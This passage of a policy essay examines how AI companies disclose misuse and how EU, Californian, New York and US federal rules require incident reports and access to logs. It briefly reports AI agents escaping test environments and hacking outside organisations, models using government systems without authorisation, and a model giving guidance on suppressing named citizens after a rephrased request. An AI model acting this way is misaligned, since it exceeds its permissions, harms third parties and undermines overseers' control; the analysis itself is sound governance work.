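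The Russian operation also reached European politics. WXXI News' *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) reports that the operators posed as an education authority in Peru and tricked schools into holding events about Stepan Bandera, a Ukrainian nationalist whose movement killed Poles and Jews. After a Polish news report about one event, a Polish member of the European Parliament suggested banning Bandera's supporters from entering the country.

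OpenAI learned much of this from reports that the operators had written with ChatGPT for their superiors, and those reports were unreliable. The operators had asked ChatGPT to find events they could take credit for, even if they had played no part in them. OpenAI could not corroborate everything they claimed. Logs are excellent evidence of what a user typed, but the claims in that text may be false.

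Google can draw on more than its own chatbot's logs. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), published in May, combines data from Gemini with the company's other research and the work of Mandiant, its business that investigates break-ins at other organisations. Google can therefore sometimes start from the victim and work back to the attacker. In the same report, Google disclosed the first case it had found of an attacker using a zero-day exploit that it believes AI produced. Such an exploit attacks a flaw that the software's maker does not yet know about. Google thinks its discovery may have prevented a large-scale attack. Google Cloud's *Threat Intelligence* page lists another report in the series, on misuse of Gemini and of other companies' tools.

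Microsoft's annual Digital Defense Report relies mostly on what the company sees while protecting its email, Windows and cloud customers. Its October 2025 edition discusses AI-written phishing and fake content as they reach their targets, when it is often impossible to tell whose model produced them. The report is therefore a poor guide to misuse of any one provider's model, but it can help confirm what the provider found. Anthropic describes Russian-linked hackers who broke into companies that run hotel Wi-Fi and used the access to send malware to guests. Microsoft had published its own account of the method in July 2026. A government that reads both accounts can be more confident about the case.

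Adding up the numbers in these reports doesn't give a total for the industry. OpenAI counts networks, more than 40 since 2024 according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Bans Accounts Tied To China, Russia, North Korea*. CNA notes that OpenAI did not disclose how many accounts were involved in the October operations. Guru and colleagues count accounts and also call them "actors", although one propagandist in Bangladesh rotated through 29 accounts. The same person may also appear in several companies' figures, since OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) points out that attackers may use different AI models at different stages of their work.

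AI companies have reached some agreement on how to describe cases without a law requiring it. Anthropic and OpenAI both rate influence operations on the Breakout Scale, which has six categories for how far a campaign spreads. OpenAI put the Russian operation in Category Five, and Anthropic put the one in the Central African Republic, which had daily radio broadcasts, in Category Four. But each company still assigns its own ratings, and there is no equivalent scale for fraud.

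### Statistics on ordinary use

Companies also publish figures on what most people do with their systems. In September 2025, OpenAI and academic economists released a study of how people use ChatGPT. By that July, ChatGPT had about 700 million weekly users, and more than 70% of messages were unrelated to work. Since February 2025, Anthropic's Economic Index has sorted Claude conversations by type of work, using software that summarizes them so that staff don't have to read them.

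These releases are valuable to labour economists but much less useful to people studying misuse. OpenAI's study covers consumer accounts, so it leaves out businesses that use the models through their own software. Its categories describe topics such as writing and technical help, so a phishing email could count as writing.

The studies show that companies can estimate what share of their users a problem affects when they want to. OpenAI knows how many people use ChatGPT each week, and it has published an estimate of the share whose conversations show signs of suicidal planning. It could publish a similar estimate for attempted fraud, with a note on how many cases its classifiers are likely to miss. Instead, in October 2025 it estimated that people use ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times as often as scammers use it to run them. That ratio is reassuring, but it doesn't show how often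 scammers use ChatGPT.

### The White House Accord and the law on sharing

The US federal government has so far preferred voluntary commitments. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI). *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), a summary by the law firm Crowell & Moring, describes a one-page document with four layers of oversight. Each company is to have internal controls on its models, a team that checks whether the controls work, an external auditor, and an independent committee of the board that receives the auditor's reports. The controls should cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats.

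An external auditor could assess how well a company's detection works, which threat reports don't show. But under the Accord the auditor reports to the company's board. None of the four layers, as Crowell & Moring describe them, commits a company to tell the government about misuse. The Accord doesn't support making its commitments law immediately, and says only that this may make sense "over time". President Biden brokered similar voluntary commitments in 2023.

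The companies also promised to meet regularly to set standards, which Crowell & Moring warns may raise antitrust concerns. Plaintiffs have already sued over the companies' alleged coordination to slow AI development. Competing companies therefore have to be careful about what information they exchange, even about safety.

US law has offered some protection for disclosures about hacking. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 shields companies from lawsuits when they follow its rules for sharing technical signs of an attack, such as a malicious internet address, with the government or each other. It also contains an antitrust exemption. Before sharing, companies must remove personal information not directly related to the threat. The Act would help a provider warn others about an attacker's servers, but it was not designed for reports of romance fraud, propaganda or virus research.

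The Act is also a fragile basis for long-term cooperation. It lapsed at the end of September 2025, and Congress then revived it through short extensions, one of which ran to 30 September 2026. A company that shares data after that date has the Act's protection only if Congress has renewed it again. A cautious lawyer might well advise waiting, and voluntary sharing would then lose much of the speed that makes it attractive.

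### What companies keep back, and why

Companies sometimes publish facts that embarrass them. Anthropic reported that Claude refused to write a report for a user linked to Chinese policing, but that when he rephrased the request, it produced guidance on suppressing ten named private citizens. Anthropic also admitted that in another case Claude had complied across many sessions. These admissions suggest that the company does not use its threat reports only as advertising.

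Still, each company chooses which cases to disclose, and some of the choices suit its commercial interests. Anthropic's section on copying accuses Chinese competitors. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) concerns a debate about AI in which OpenAI has a large stake. The findings may be entirely correct, but readers cannot tell whether a kind of misuse that is more common, or more awkward for the company, went unreported.

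Outsiders can check the part of an operation that happens in public. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes accounts that promoted the International Burke Institute, a supposed community of experts. Fortune (2026) contacted one author listed on the institute's public website, who had not known it was using her name, and found that other listed experts had died before the institute was founded. The institute rejected the suggestion that it was not a legitimate think tank. Nobody outside Anthropic and the authorities it briefed can run a similar check on the virologists' platform, because Anthropic withheld the names of the institutions and countries.

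Anthropic had good reasons for withholding users' identities. The people involved in its biological cases are working scientists, it does not claim that they meant any harm, and naming them could put them in danger. Publishing account details can also implicate the wrong person. A French-speaking activist spent a month attacking political parties and media organisations using only stolen API keys, and in the logs his activity was mixed with that of the keys' real owners.

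Companies also worry that if they explained exactly which requests their classifiers caught and which they missed, attackers would learn how to phrase requests that get through. This is a real risk, since some users already look for weaker safeguards. Anthropic found that the Chinese AI company Zhipu gave up on one Claude model and switched to an older one, and to a competitor's model, because it judged their safeguards to be weaker.

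These arguments justify keeping names, prompts and detection methods out of public reports, but they are much less convincing as a reason to withhold totals. A regulator could learn a good deal from the number of accounts that Anthropic closed for fraud last month, or from an estimate of how many it missed, while a fraudster would learn almost nothing. Companies could give governments the details that are too dangerous to publish on a confidential basis, as they already do with some of them.

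A company that publishes voluntarily can stop. Anthropic issued threat reports in March, August and November 2025, and the next full one came ten months later, although it made smaller disclosures in between. There is no sign that Anthropic or OpenAI plans to stop. But Twitter began releasing data in 2018 on the state-backed influence campaigns it had removed, researchers came to depend on it, and the programme stalled within months of Elon Musk buying the company in 2022.

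## The case for a legal duty to report serious incidents

Twitter could let its disclosure programme lapse because no law required it. A legal duty removes that choice, at least for the gravest events, and also binds companies that have never volunteered anything. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) argues that reporting an incident can limit further harm and expose weak safeguards, though it doesn't prevent the hazard behind the incident. Without reports, officials may learn of a problem late or by chance. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, found in 2024 that the UK's technology ministry had no central, up-to-date picture of AI incidents, including misuse. The think tank argued that the government should stop finding out about new harms from the news.

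Supporters of a duty often point to industries with decades of experience in incident reporting. In *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, Wei and Heim compared nine in the US: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. Eight of the nine do not rely on independent databases alone.

The US Food and Drug Administration relies heavily on mandatory reporting to learn about problems with medical devices. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that manufacturers' mandatory reports make up 90% of those in its central database. Consumers rarely report problems to the government themselves. In a European Commission poll, people with a faulty product reported it to the retailer or service provider 81% of the time, but to a government agency only 10% of the time. If people harmed through a chatbot behave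 similarly, the provider will learn of many cases that the government doesn't.

In cybersecurity, a reporting duty seems to have changed how companies behave. Wei and Heim describe research which found that US state laws making companies report data breaches to the state attorney general reduced identity-theft complaints by 10.1% on average. This may be because firms took more care knowing they would have to report a breach. Some states exempted breaches of encrypted data, and companies used the exemption even when thieves had also taken the encryption key. Where states closed this loophole, complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1%.

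Vague wording also lets companies avoid reporting. When the US road-safety regulator did not make clear which documents about defects it required, carmakers denied that defects existed or affected safety. One carmaker later recalled vehicles for the same problem the regulator had identified.

Aviation rules also protect the people who report. Airlines must report certain accidents, while pilots and other staff can choose to report smaller errors to the Aviation Safety Reporting System. NASA runs the system because it doesn't regulate airlines. NASA removes names from the reports, and the aviation regulator can't use them to punish anyone, with some exceptions. The system has received more than 2 million reports since 1975 and has provided information that was unavailable elsewhere.

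Protecting people who report incidents also makes it harder to hold anyone responsible. Wei and Heim found that few systems succeed both in helping people learn from incidents and in punishing those at fault, because people are less candid when they expect a fine. A government that wants both may need two systems.

### The European Union's two duties

The EU AI Act defines a "serious incident" as an event or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Because the definition includes indirect harm, misuse can plausibly qualify. If a criminal used an AI model to shut down a power grid, the provider might well have to report it, but it would not have to report an attempt that it blocked.

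Article 55(1)(c) of the EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, and where appropriate to national authorities. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations carries this risk. Providers must report "without undue delay", but the Act sets no specific deadline.

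The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice fills in the detail. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, a guide by a law firm, the provider has:

- 2 days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model's weights (the files that make up a trained model)
- 10 days for a death
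- 15 days for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment.

The first report covers the dates, the harm and who suffered it, the chain of events, the model involved, the evidence, the provider's response and any action it recommends to the authorities. The provider can note anything it doesn't yet know. It then sends an update every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. The final report adds an analysis of the root cause, including the inputs that led to the harmful output, and any connected patterns, such as data on near misses. The provider must keep the documents for at least five years. OpenAI normally keeps API logs for only 30 days, so a provider that is slow to notice an incident may already have deleted the evidence.

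Signing the Code is voluntary, and Meta declined in 2025. Companies that don't sign must still report under Article 55, but they have more room to argue about what "undue delay" means. The duty has applied since August 2025, and since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act requires authorities to protect trade secrets and other confidential information in the reports. act legal says that, according to the Commission, a report isn't an admission of wrongdoing, but doubts whether this will hold in practice.

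Article 73 covers "high-risk" AI systems, such as those used in hiring, credit scoring and policing. Providers must report serious incidents to the national authority in the country where they happened, within 2 days if critical infrastructure is disrupted, 10 days if someone dies and 15 days otherwise. They can send an incomplete report first. General chatbots usually fall outside the high-risk category, so Article 73 matters less for misuse than Article 55.

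In 2026 the EU amended the Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI and postponed the main high-risk rules to December 2027, or August 2028 for AI built into products that other EU laws already regulate. Article 73 is in a different chapter from the postponed rules, so it has formally applied since August 2026. But it binds only providers of high-risk systems, and the postponed rules include those that determine which systems are high-risk. Providers are therefore unlikely to have to report any incidents under Article 73 before December 2027.

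The amendments also changed who receives some of the reports. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) notes that a defined class of providers, broadly companies that build a system on their own general-purpose model, now reports to the AI Office instead of national authorities, with the same deadlines. The same study looked for incident-reporting rules outside the US and China and found only three that set both a deadline and a consequence for missing it, two of them from the EU.

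The European Commission published draft guidance on Article 73 and a reporting template in September 2025. It invited comments until 7 November (European Commission, *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*, 2025). Companies shouldn't treat the draft's definitions as final unless the Commission has confirmed them.

### California and New York

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires developers of frontier models to report a "critical safety incident" to the California Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. The law defines frontier models as general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

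Sidhu and colleagues set out the four kinds of event that qualify:

- someone gains access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this results in death or injury
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
- outside a test designed to provoke it, a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

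Misuse would usually have to qualify under the second heading, which has a very high threshold. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The incident must also be of a particular kind, such as expert-level help with a biological weapon or a cyberattack that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight. A romance fraud that cost its victims $10 million would be far below the threshold. Even a cyberattack that exceeded it might not count if a human hacker had directed the model throughout.

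The report is short and must give the date of the event, explain why it qualifies, describe it in plain terms and state whether it involved the developer's internal use of a model. The public can't obtain these reports through a records request, but the Office of Emergency Services can pass them to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies. California's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation from developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Each penalty would be less than 0.2% of the developer's annual revenue, compared with a maximum of 3% in the EU.

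New York's RAISE Act originally tied safety incidents to the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or $1 billion in damage. Sidhu and colleagues report that the final version adopts California's definition. Its deadline is stricter than California's, giving developers 72 hours to report after they determine that an incident has occurred. They will report to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services when the law takes effect on 1 January 2027. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

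California's SB 243 covers companion chatbots and concerns harm from intense use more than misuse. From July 2027, operators must tell the state's Office of Suicide Prevention each year how many times they referred a user to a crisis service, and describe how they detect and respond to suicidal thoughts. The reports can't contain personal information, and the office must publish the data on its website. People who suffer an injury because an operator broke the law can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

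Of these laws, only this one requires a regular total instead of a report on each serious incident. The total will be hard to interpret, because the operator doesn't have to report how many people used the chatbot. Still, the law shows that a legislature can require a statistic from companies without asking for anyone's conversations.

| Law | Who reports, and to whom | What triggers a report | Deadline | Maximum penalty |
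|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of the most advanced general-purpose models, to the AI Office | Serious incident | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the Code of Practice | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems, to national authorities or, for some, the AI Office | Serious incident | 2, 10 or 15 days | Administrative fines |
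| California SB 53 | Frontier developers, to the Office of Emergency Services | Critical safety incident | 15 days; 24 hours if life is at imminent risk | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | Frontier developers, to an office in the Department of Financial Services | Critical safety incident | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million |
| California SB 243 | Companion chatbot operators, to the Office of Suicide Prevention | None; the report is a yearly total | Yearly from July 2027 | Private lawsuits for damages |

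### The federal demand of October 2026

The US has no comparable federal law. On 9 October 2026, however, the leaders of the Super Intelligence Force, a task force President Trump had announced five days earlier, told AI companies to immediately disclose incidents involving their models. Anthropic had just informed the government that its models had used government and other systems without authorisation. *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) includes the leaders' full statement, which called notification "not optional" and "a critical national security obligation".

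The statement probably has no legal force of its own. Congress can create a reporting duty by passing a law, and a federal agency can create one by rule if a law gives it that power. The task force did neither. Crowell & Moring describes the task force's role as coordinating federal policy and writing a report on AI's risks and opportunities. The statement cited no statute, didn't define an incident and set no penalty. It referred instead to the administration's voluntary agreement with the leading companies. Curi and colleagues noted that the enforcement mechanism was unclear.

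Ignoring the demand could still be risky, because the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, helps lead the task force. According to Shorouk News' *توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني*, an Arabic account of Bloomberg's reporting, the FTC took preliminary steps toward legal action over the safety of AI products within days of the companies signing the accord. But the FTC would have to show that a company had treated consumers unfairly or deceived them, which is different from showing that it had failed to report an incident.

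The task force did not discuss any new laws or rules at its first formal meeting on 15 October, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026), which drew on Bloomberg's coverage. Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, took on the job of building a system for companies to warn the government of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. Two days later, Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence and head of the task force, publicly cited Anthropic's case as a reason the task force was considering mandatory reporting (MeriTalk, 2026). The task force would not have needed to consider this if the statement of 9 October had already created a binding duty.

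On 16 October the National Security Agency, the federal standards institute NIST and the cybersecurity agency CISA published ten voluntary practices for handling incidents while companies train and test AI agents. The practices include channels for sharing reports of incidents and near misses with the government, but they deal mainly with system failures. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that a "control incident" must involve significant actions that nobody instructed the AI to take. If an outsider manipulates an agent into attacking a network, the agencies treat its actions as instructed. Michael's system would give the government more information about misuse, since it's meant to cover jailbreaks and hacks.

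The Justice Department announced its own AI task force on 5 November. Its founding memorandum, as summarised in National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force*, covers misuse by foreign states, criminal organisations and fraudsters. The six tasks it lists concern the department's own investigations, lawsuits and policy advice, and none requires companies to report incidents.

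By mid-November the administration was talking more about incentives than penalties. *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* (CNA) reports that on 12 November Michael described progress on national standards for reporting safety incidents. Officials also discussed how to encourage banks, energy companies and other critical businesses to report attacks without fear of legal consequences. CNA added that the 2015 law protecting companies that share cyber threat information was due to expire in December, so Congress had evidently extended it beyond September.

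Accounts of the proposed legal relief differ. Shorouk News reports that officials urged agencies to limit liability for cybersecurity incidents for 12 months so that AI companies would report serious ones. Geller's *White House task force says companies deserve liability relief for AI-fueled cyberattacks* describes it as relief for companies whose defences had been overwhelmed by AI. The first policy would protect AI companies, which may have built the system that carried out an attack, while the second would protect the victims of attacks, such as banks.

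On 3 December officials and company leaders set deadlines for four goals, including hiring external auditors by the end of the month. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), quoting Semafor, still described the underlying accord as nonbinding. None of these steps created a legal duty to report incidents or a penalty for not reporting them. The task force's recommendations are due in February 2027.

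### Whether to include near misses

Most of these laws apply only after serious harm, and people who study accidents tend to think this is too late. Wei and Heim cite a hospital study in which 82% of reported safety incidents caused no harm and fewer than 1% caused major harm. They also give an estimate that near misses can be up to 300 times as common as harmful events. A regulator that hears only about the worst cases therefore has few examples to learn from.

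The laws cover near misses only in part. California's fourth category can cover a deception that has not yet hurt anyone, but it concerns the model's own behaviour, not its misuse. Providers that follow the EU's Code may have to include near-miss data in a report, but only after a serious incident. According to Hoefer's *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (2026), the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, recommends extending reporting rules to near misses. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) proposes extending Article 73 to all types of incident and offering liability protection or regulatory credit to companies that disclose near misses.

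The difficulty with requiring reports of near misses is the number of them. If a regulator received 50 reports of serious harm a year and near misses were 300 times as common, it would receive another 15,000. The numbers could be far higher for misuse. Anthropic banned about 63,000 accounts a day in the first half of 2026, and many of those bans might count as near misses under a broad definition. Amazon sent about a million mistaken reports to the US child-abuse hotline because it passed on everything its software flagged.

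A better rule would probably separate common misuse from rare and dangerous attempts. A provider could send monthly totals for blocked phishing requests, with an estimate of how many its software missed, and individual reports only for the most dangerous attempts, such as serious work on a biological weapon. The regulator would have to define those attempts carefully, or companies would exploit the wording as the carmakers did.

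### Voluntary and confidential reports

Some researchers would prefer to copy aviation's voluntary reporting system, which NASA runs. The US rail regulator tried this with a confidential programme, also run by NASA, but only 23 of about 800 railway companies took part. Some of those withdrew because they thought it wasn't working.

Wei and Heim give several reasons why AI may be closer to rail. AI companies compete intensely and have been reluctant to share technical information. Aviation's regulator runs some of its other voluntary programmes with trade unions, which barely exist in the AI industry. A regulator that cooperates closely with a few powerful companies could also become too sympathetic to them. A voluntary scheme seems unlikely to overcome these problems unless companies also have a duty to report the worst cases.

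Dixon and Frase (2024), in *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, propose requiring companies to report serious incidents while letting employees and the public report anything else voluntarily. Employee reports matter because a company may not recognise or want to admit that an event meets the legal definition. But Wei and Heim note that people fear retaliation even when a system is anonymous, and that anonymous reports are harder to investigate because investigators cannot question the people who filed them.

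Companies have their own reasons to be guarded. Hoefer points out that a candid report may show a plaintiff or prosecutor what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers knew. One solution is to protect the report but not the facts in it. The US Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 does this for cyberattacks by barring courts from admitting a required report as evidence, while still letting plaintiffs seek logs and emails that existed independently of it. This seems fairer than general relief from liability, which could leave victims without compensation.

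### Overlapping duties

An incident may fall under several laws at once. Suppose hackers steal a frontier model's weights along with some European customers' personal data, and nobody is hurt. The provider would normally have 72 hours to notify a data protection regulator under the EU's privacy law, the GDPR. If it follows the Code of Practice, it would have five days to notify the AI Office. California and New York would probably require no report, because they count stolen weights as an incident only when someone dies or is injured. If a criminal later used the stolen model to kill someone, the provider could have to file further reports in the EU, California and New York, each with a different deadline.

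The deadlines also start at different moments. California's starts when the developer discovers the incident, and New York's when the developer determines that one has occurred. Neither helps much if the company takes months to notice an incident, as Anthropic did with one of those behind the federal demand. A company that monitors its systems poorly could therefore meet every deadline and still report very late.

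Governments can reduce duplicate reporting in several ways. The US Coast Guard's National Response Center takes reports of oil spills, railway accidents and suspicious activity at sea, then passes each to the right agency. SB 53 lets California accept compliance with a federal reporting standard in place of its own if the federal one is at least as strict. The EU's Code lets providers group similar incidents in one report if they meet the deadline for the earliest incident. A single form would also help, but it would need separate fields for different kinds of event, which the hotline's "Generative AI" checkbox doesn't distinguish.

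### Sharing reports across borders

A fraudster banned in one country can target people in another, so a national regulator may hold only part of a case. Sidhu and colleagues describe a common reporting framework that the OECD published in 2025 as a benchmark for different countries. The European Commission says that it is trying to align its own approach with this framework. Alignment would make reports easier to compare, but it wouldn't require governments to share them with each other.

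Other proposals go further. The UN's AI advisory body has called for a global reporting system. *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) argues that governments should treat frontier AI as they treat nuclear power and aviation, with a legally required system for incidents that threaten national security. The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention Preparedness Athens 2025 Report* (2026) describes closed-door talks on the institutions countries would need to prevent and prepare for serious incidents. As a working example, the International Atomic Energy Agency runs separate reporting systems for nuclear power plants, fuel facilities and research reactors.

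Reports of misuse are harder to share than reports of mechanical faults, because a detailed account of a successful jailbreak could help other criminals. Governments may also suspect each other of the misuse in question. Companies have their own agreement to exchange information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities, but Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) found the details of its use unclear. As a modest first step, regulators could exchange incident totals and short descriptions of new methods, and share technical details only with countries they trust.

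### Published counts

*Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) assesses reporting systems partly on whether officials have published records of receiving or handling specific AI incidents since 2024. Regulators can publish such records. Since 2021, for example, the US road-safety regulator has required companies to report crashes involving automated driving systems, and it publishes the data.

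These laws set 1 January 2027 as the earliest date for official figures on frontier models. From then on, California's Office of Emergency Services must send the legislature and governor a yearly summary of critical safety incidents, anonymised and aggregated. The figures on crisis referrals under SB 243 will follow later that year. Neither of the EU's duties sets a date for publishing a count. If California reports few or no incidents, that will reveal little about fraud or ordinary hacking, because its law excludes nearly all of both.

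## The case for regulators' power to demand records and logs

An incident report contains only what a company noticed and decided to report. The European Commission ran into this limit in 2026, after AI agents at OpenAI and Anthropic escaped from their test environments and hacked outside organisations. In November, Henna Virkkunen, the EU commissioner for technology, confirmed that the companies had reported incidents under the EU AI Act, but said the Commission still had no overall picture. According to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), she added that the Commission had learned of some cases from the press, and that companies sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing.

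Misuse is even harder to count than system failures. If one provider reports far less fraud than another, its users may be more honest or its classifiers may be worse at detecting it, and the reports alone can't show which. A regulator could get closer to the answer by asking how each company looks for fraud and then checking a sample of its records.

Regulators have had mixed results when requesting information without the power to enforce their requests. In March, before the EU AI Office could enforce the rules on general-purpose models, an official said that some smaller providers had been forthcoming but larger ones hesitated to share information, including a summary of training data that the law already required (Bertuzzi, 2026, *EU AI Office would like companies to be more active on compliance*).

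### Four kinds of power

A regulator may have the power to:

- make companies keep logs for a set time
- demand answers and documents
- obtain the logs themselves
- inspect a company's premises or systems.

Suppose a regulator suspects that a provider misses most of the romance fraud on its chatbot. The regulator can ask how many accounts the provider closed for fraud and how it tests its classifiers, but the provider's staff and lawyers will write the answer. With the logs, the regulator's own analysts can check whether the classifiers missed obvious cases. During an inspection, officials can also question engineers and look for internal test results that the written answer left out. They can't examine conversations that the provider deleted a month earlier, so a duty to keep logs matters even if nobody expects to read most of them.

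Some of these powers intrude on users much more than others. A company can answer written questions about its detection methods without disclosing personal data, so a questionnaire is much easier to justify than collecting users' conversations.

### The EU's logging rules

*Article 12* of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks, monitor the system after its release and follow how it operates. The Act is most specific about remote biometric identification, such as software that matches faces in a crowd against a police database. Logs from these systems must show when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, which input produced a match and who checked the result.

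Providers must keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless another law sets a different period, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*. Article 26 sets the same minimum for deployers, according to *Record-Keeping*, a compliance guide from the company BAUER GROUP. OpenAI normally keeps API logs for about a sixth of that time.

Article 21 gives national authorities access to a provider's logs if they explain why they need them, so they don't have to rely on the provider's summary.

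The EU AI Act's logging rules do not cover most chatbot use because the Act classifies systems mainly by purpose, and an ordinary chatbot is not high-risk. National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness* explains that lighter duties apply to such chatbots, such as telling users that they are dealing with AI. A company that used an OpenAI model to rank job applicants, a high-risk use, would need to keep logs, but the rules would not apply when a fraudster asked ChatGPT to write messages to a victim.

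Even where the rules apply, a log of "events" doesn't have to contain everything a user typed. The logging duty is also one of the high-risk rules that the EU postponed, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12* notes, so it won't begin before December 2027. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) notes that systems already on the market by then will generally be covered only if their design changes significantly. A recruitment tool launched in 2026 could operate for years without having to meet the logging standard.

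### The EU's power to question and inspect

For general-purpose models, *Article 91* of the EU's AI Act lets the European Commission demand the documents that providers must already prepare, along with any other information it needs to assess compliance. The Commission must state the legal basis, purpose and deadline of each request. This power seems broad enough to cover statistics on misuse, since providers of the most advanced models must assess and reduce systemic risks. It is less clear whether the Commission could demand users' conversations, because it would have to show that it needed them to assess compliance, and EU privacy law would still apply.

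If the answers are insufficient, the AI Office can evaluate the model. It can also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks, especially after a warning from its scientific panel. The European Commission's *Article 92* allows access through an API or other technical means, including source code.

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out how far that access can go. The Commission may ask for a model's weights, the infrastructure that hosts it and every level of access that the provider's own employees have. It can also tell the provider to stop logging the Commission's activity, so that the company can't see which tests officials are running. This is a strong power for finding out what a model can do, but it is less suited to finding out what users have done, because it covers the model, not a database of past conversations.

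The AI Office has separate powers over some complete AI systems. These include systems whose provider also made the underlying model, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, according to Mondaq, which republishes law firms' articles. *Article 75a*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, lets officials enter a company's premises in the EU, examine and copy data, question staff and seal records during an inspection. They can use these powers before opening a formal investigation, though national law may require a judge to approve an inspection.

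The AI Office can also order a company to keep data that the office considers necessary for checking compliance. This could stop the usual 30-day deletion once officials suspect a problem, but it is unclear whether the office could make a provider start storing content it had promised a customer not to keep.

Inspections of this kind are probably the EU's best way to get chatbot logs, but officials can inspect only to check compliance with the AI Act, and most fraud by users does not put the provider in breach of it. Inspections are more likely to help with sexual deepfakes, because the EU's 2026 amendments added AI that generates non-consensual intimate images to the Act's prohibited practices. Officials investigating a breach would have good reason to look at prompts and outputs, but they could use what they collected only for the purposes of the Act.

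### The first requests, August 2026

The AI Office gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026 and first used them three weeks later, when it requested information from providers. Mätzler, whose firm represents providers in the EU and who is well placed to know when they received the requests, gives the date as 24 August in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq gives 29 August, which can't be right, because Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported on 26 August that the Commission had sent the requests that week. Borak (2026) reported them the same day in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*. The confusion may come from a LinkedIn post that Virkkunen published the following weekend, which Boursorama's *Après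 une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises* quotes.

More than 30 companies in the US, Europe and Asia received requests, but many of the requests concerned copyright. Euractiv reports that the safety questions went to some developers of the most advanced models. Virkkunen said the Commission did not need to ask every provider, because it had already been in close contact with some. She later named OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies as recipients, according to Inside IT's *EU will von OpenAI und Anthropic Klarheit über KI-Risiken* (2026).

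The safety questions covered how companies protect their models from theft, how much access they give outside evaluators and how they act on outside safety recommendations. The Commission also asked how companies monitor the use of a model after releasing it, which is the question most relevant to misuse. A useful answer would explain which kinds of abuse the company looks for, how often its software misses them and what the company does after the software flags a conversation. No public account suggests that the Commission asked for the conversations themselves.

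The first requests were probably binding but carried little immediate risk of a fine. They went to providers of general-purpose models, and Article 91 obliges those providers to supply what the Commission requests, without mentioning a voluntary version. Euractiv also describes a legal duty to answer, and says the Commission can follow an unanswered request with a second one, then fine a company that still doesn't respond. There is some doubt because, according to Mätzler, each letter was titled "Simple request for information". For AI systems such as chatbots, Article 75a uses "simple request" to mean one that a company may decline to answer, although the AI Office can fine it for a misleading reply.

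The companies replied, and the AI Office began analysing their answers. It then sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about the summer's incidents. Virkkunen dated these questions to 6 November, but Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* refers to requests in October, so there may have been more than one round. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the November questions included how the companies had changed their safety practices and whether new models were becoming technically harder to monitor.

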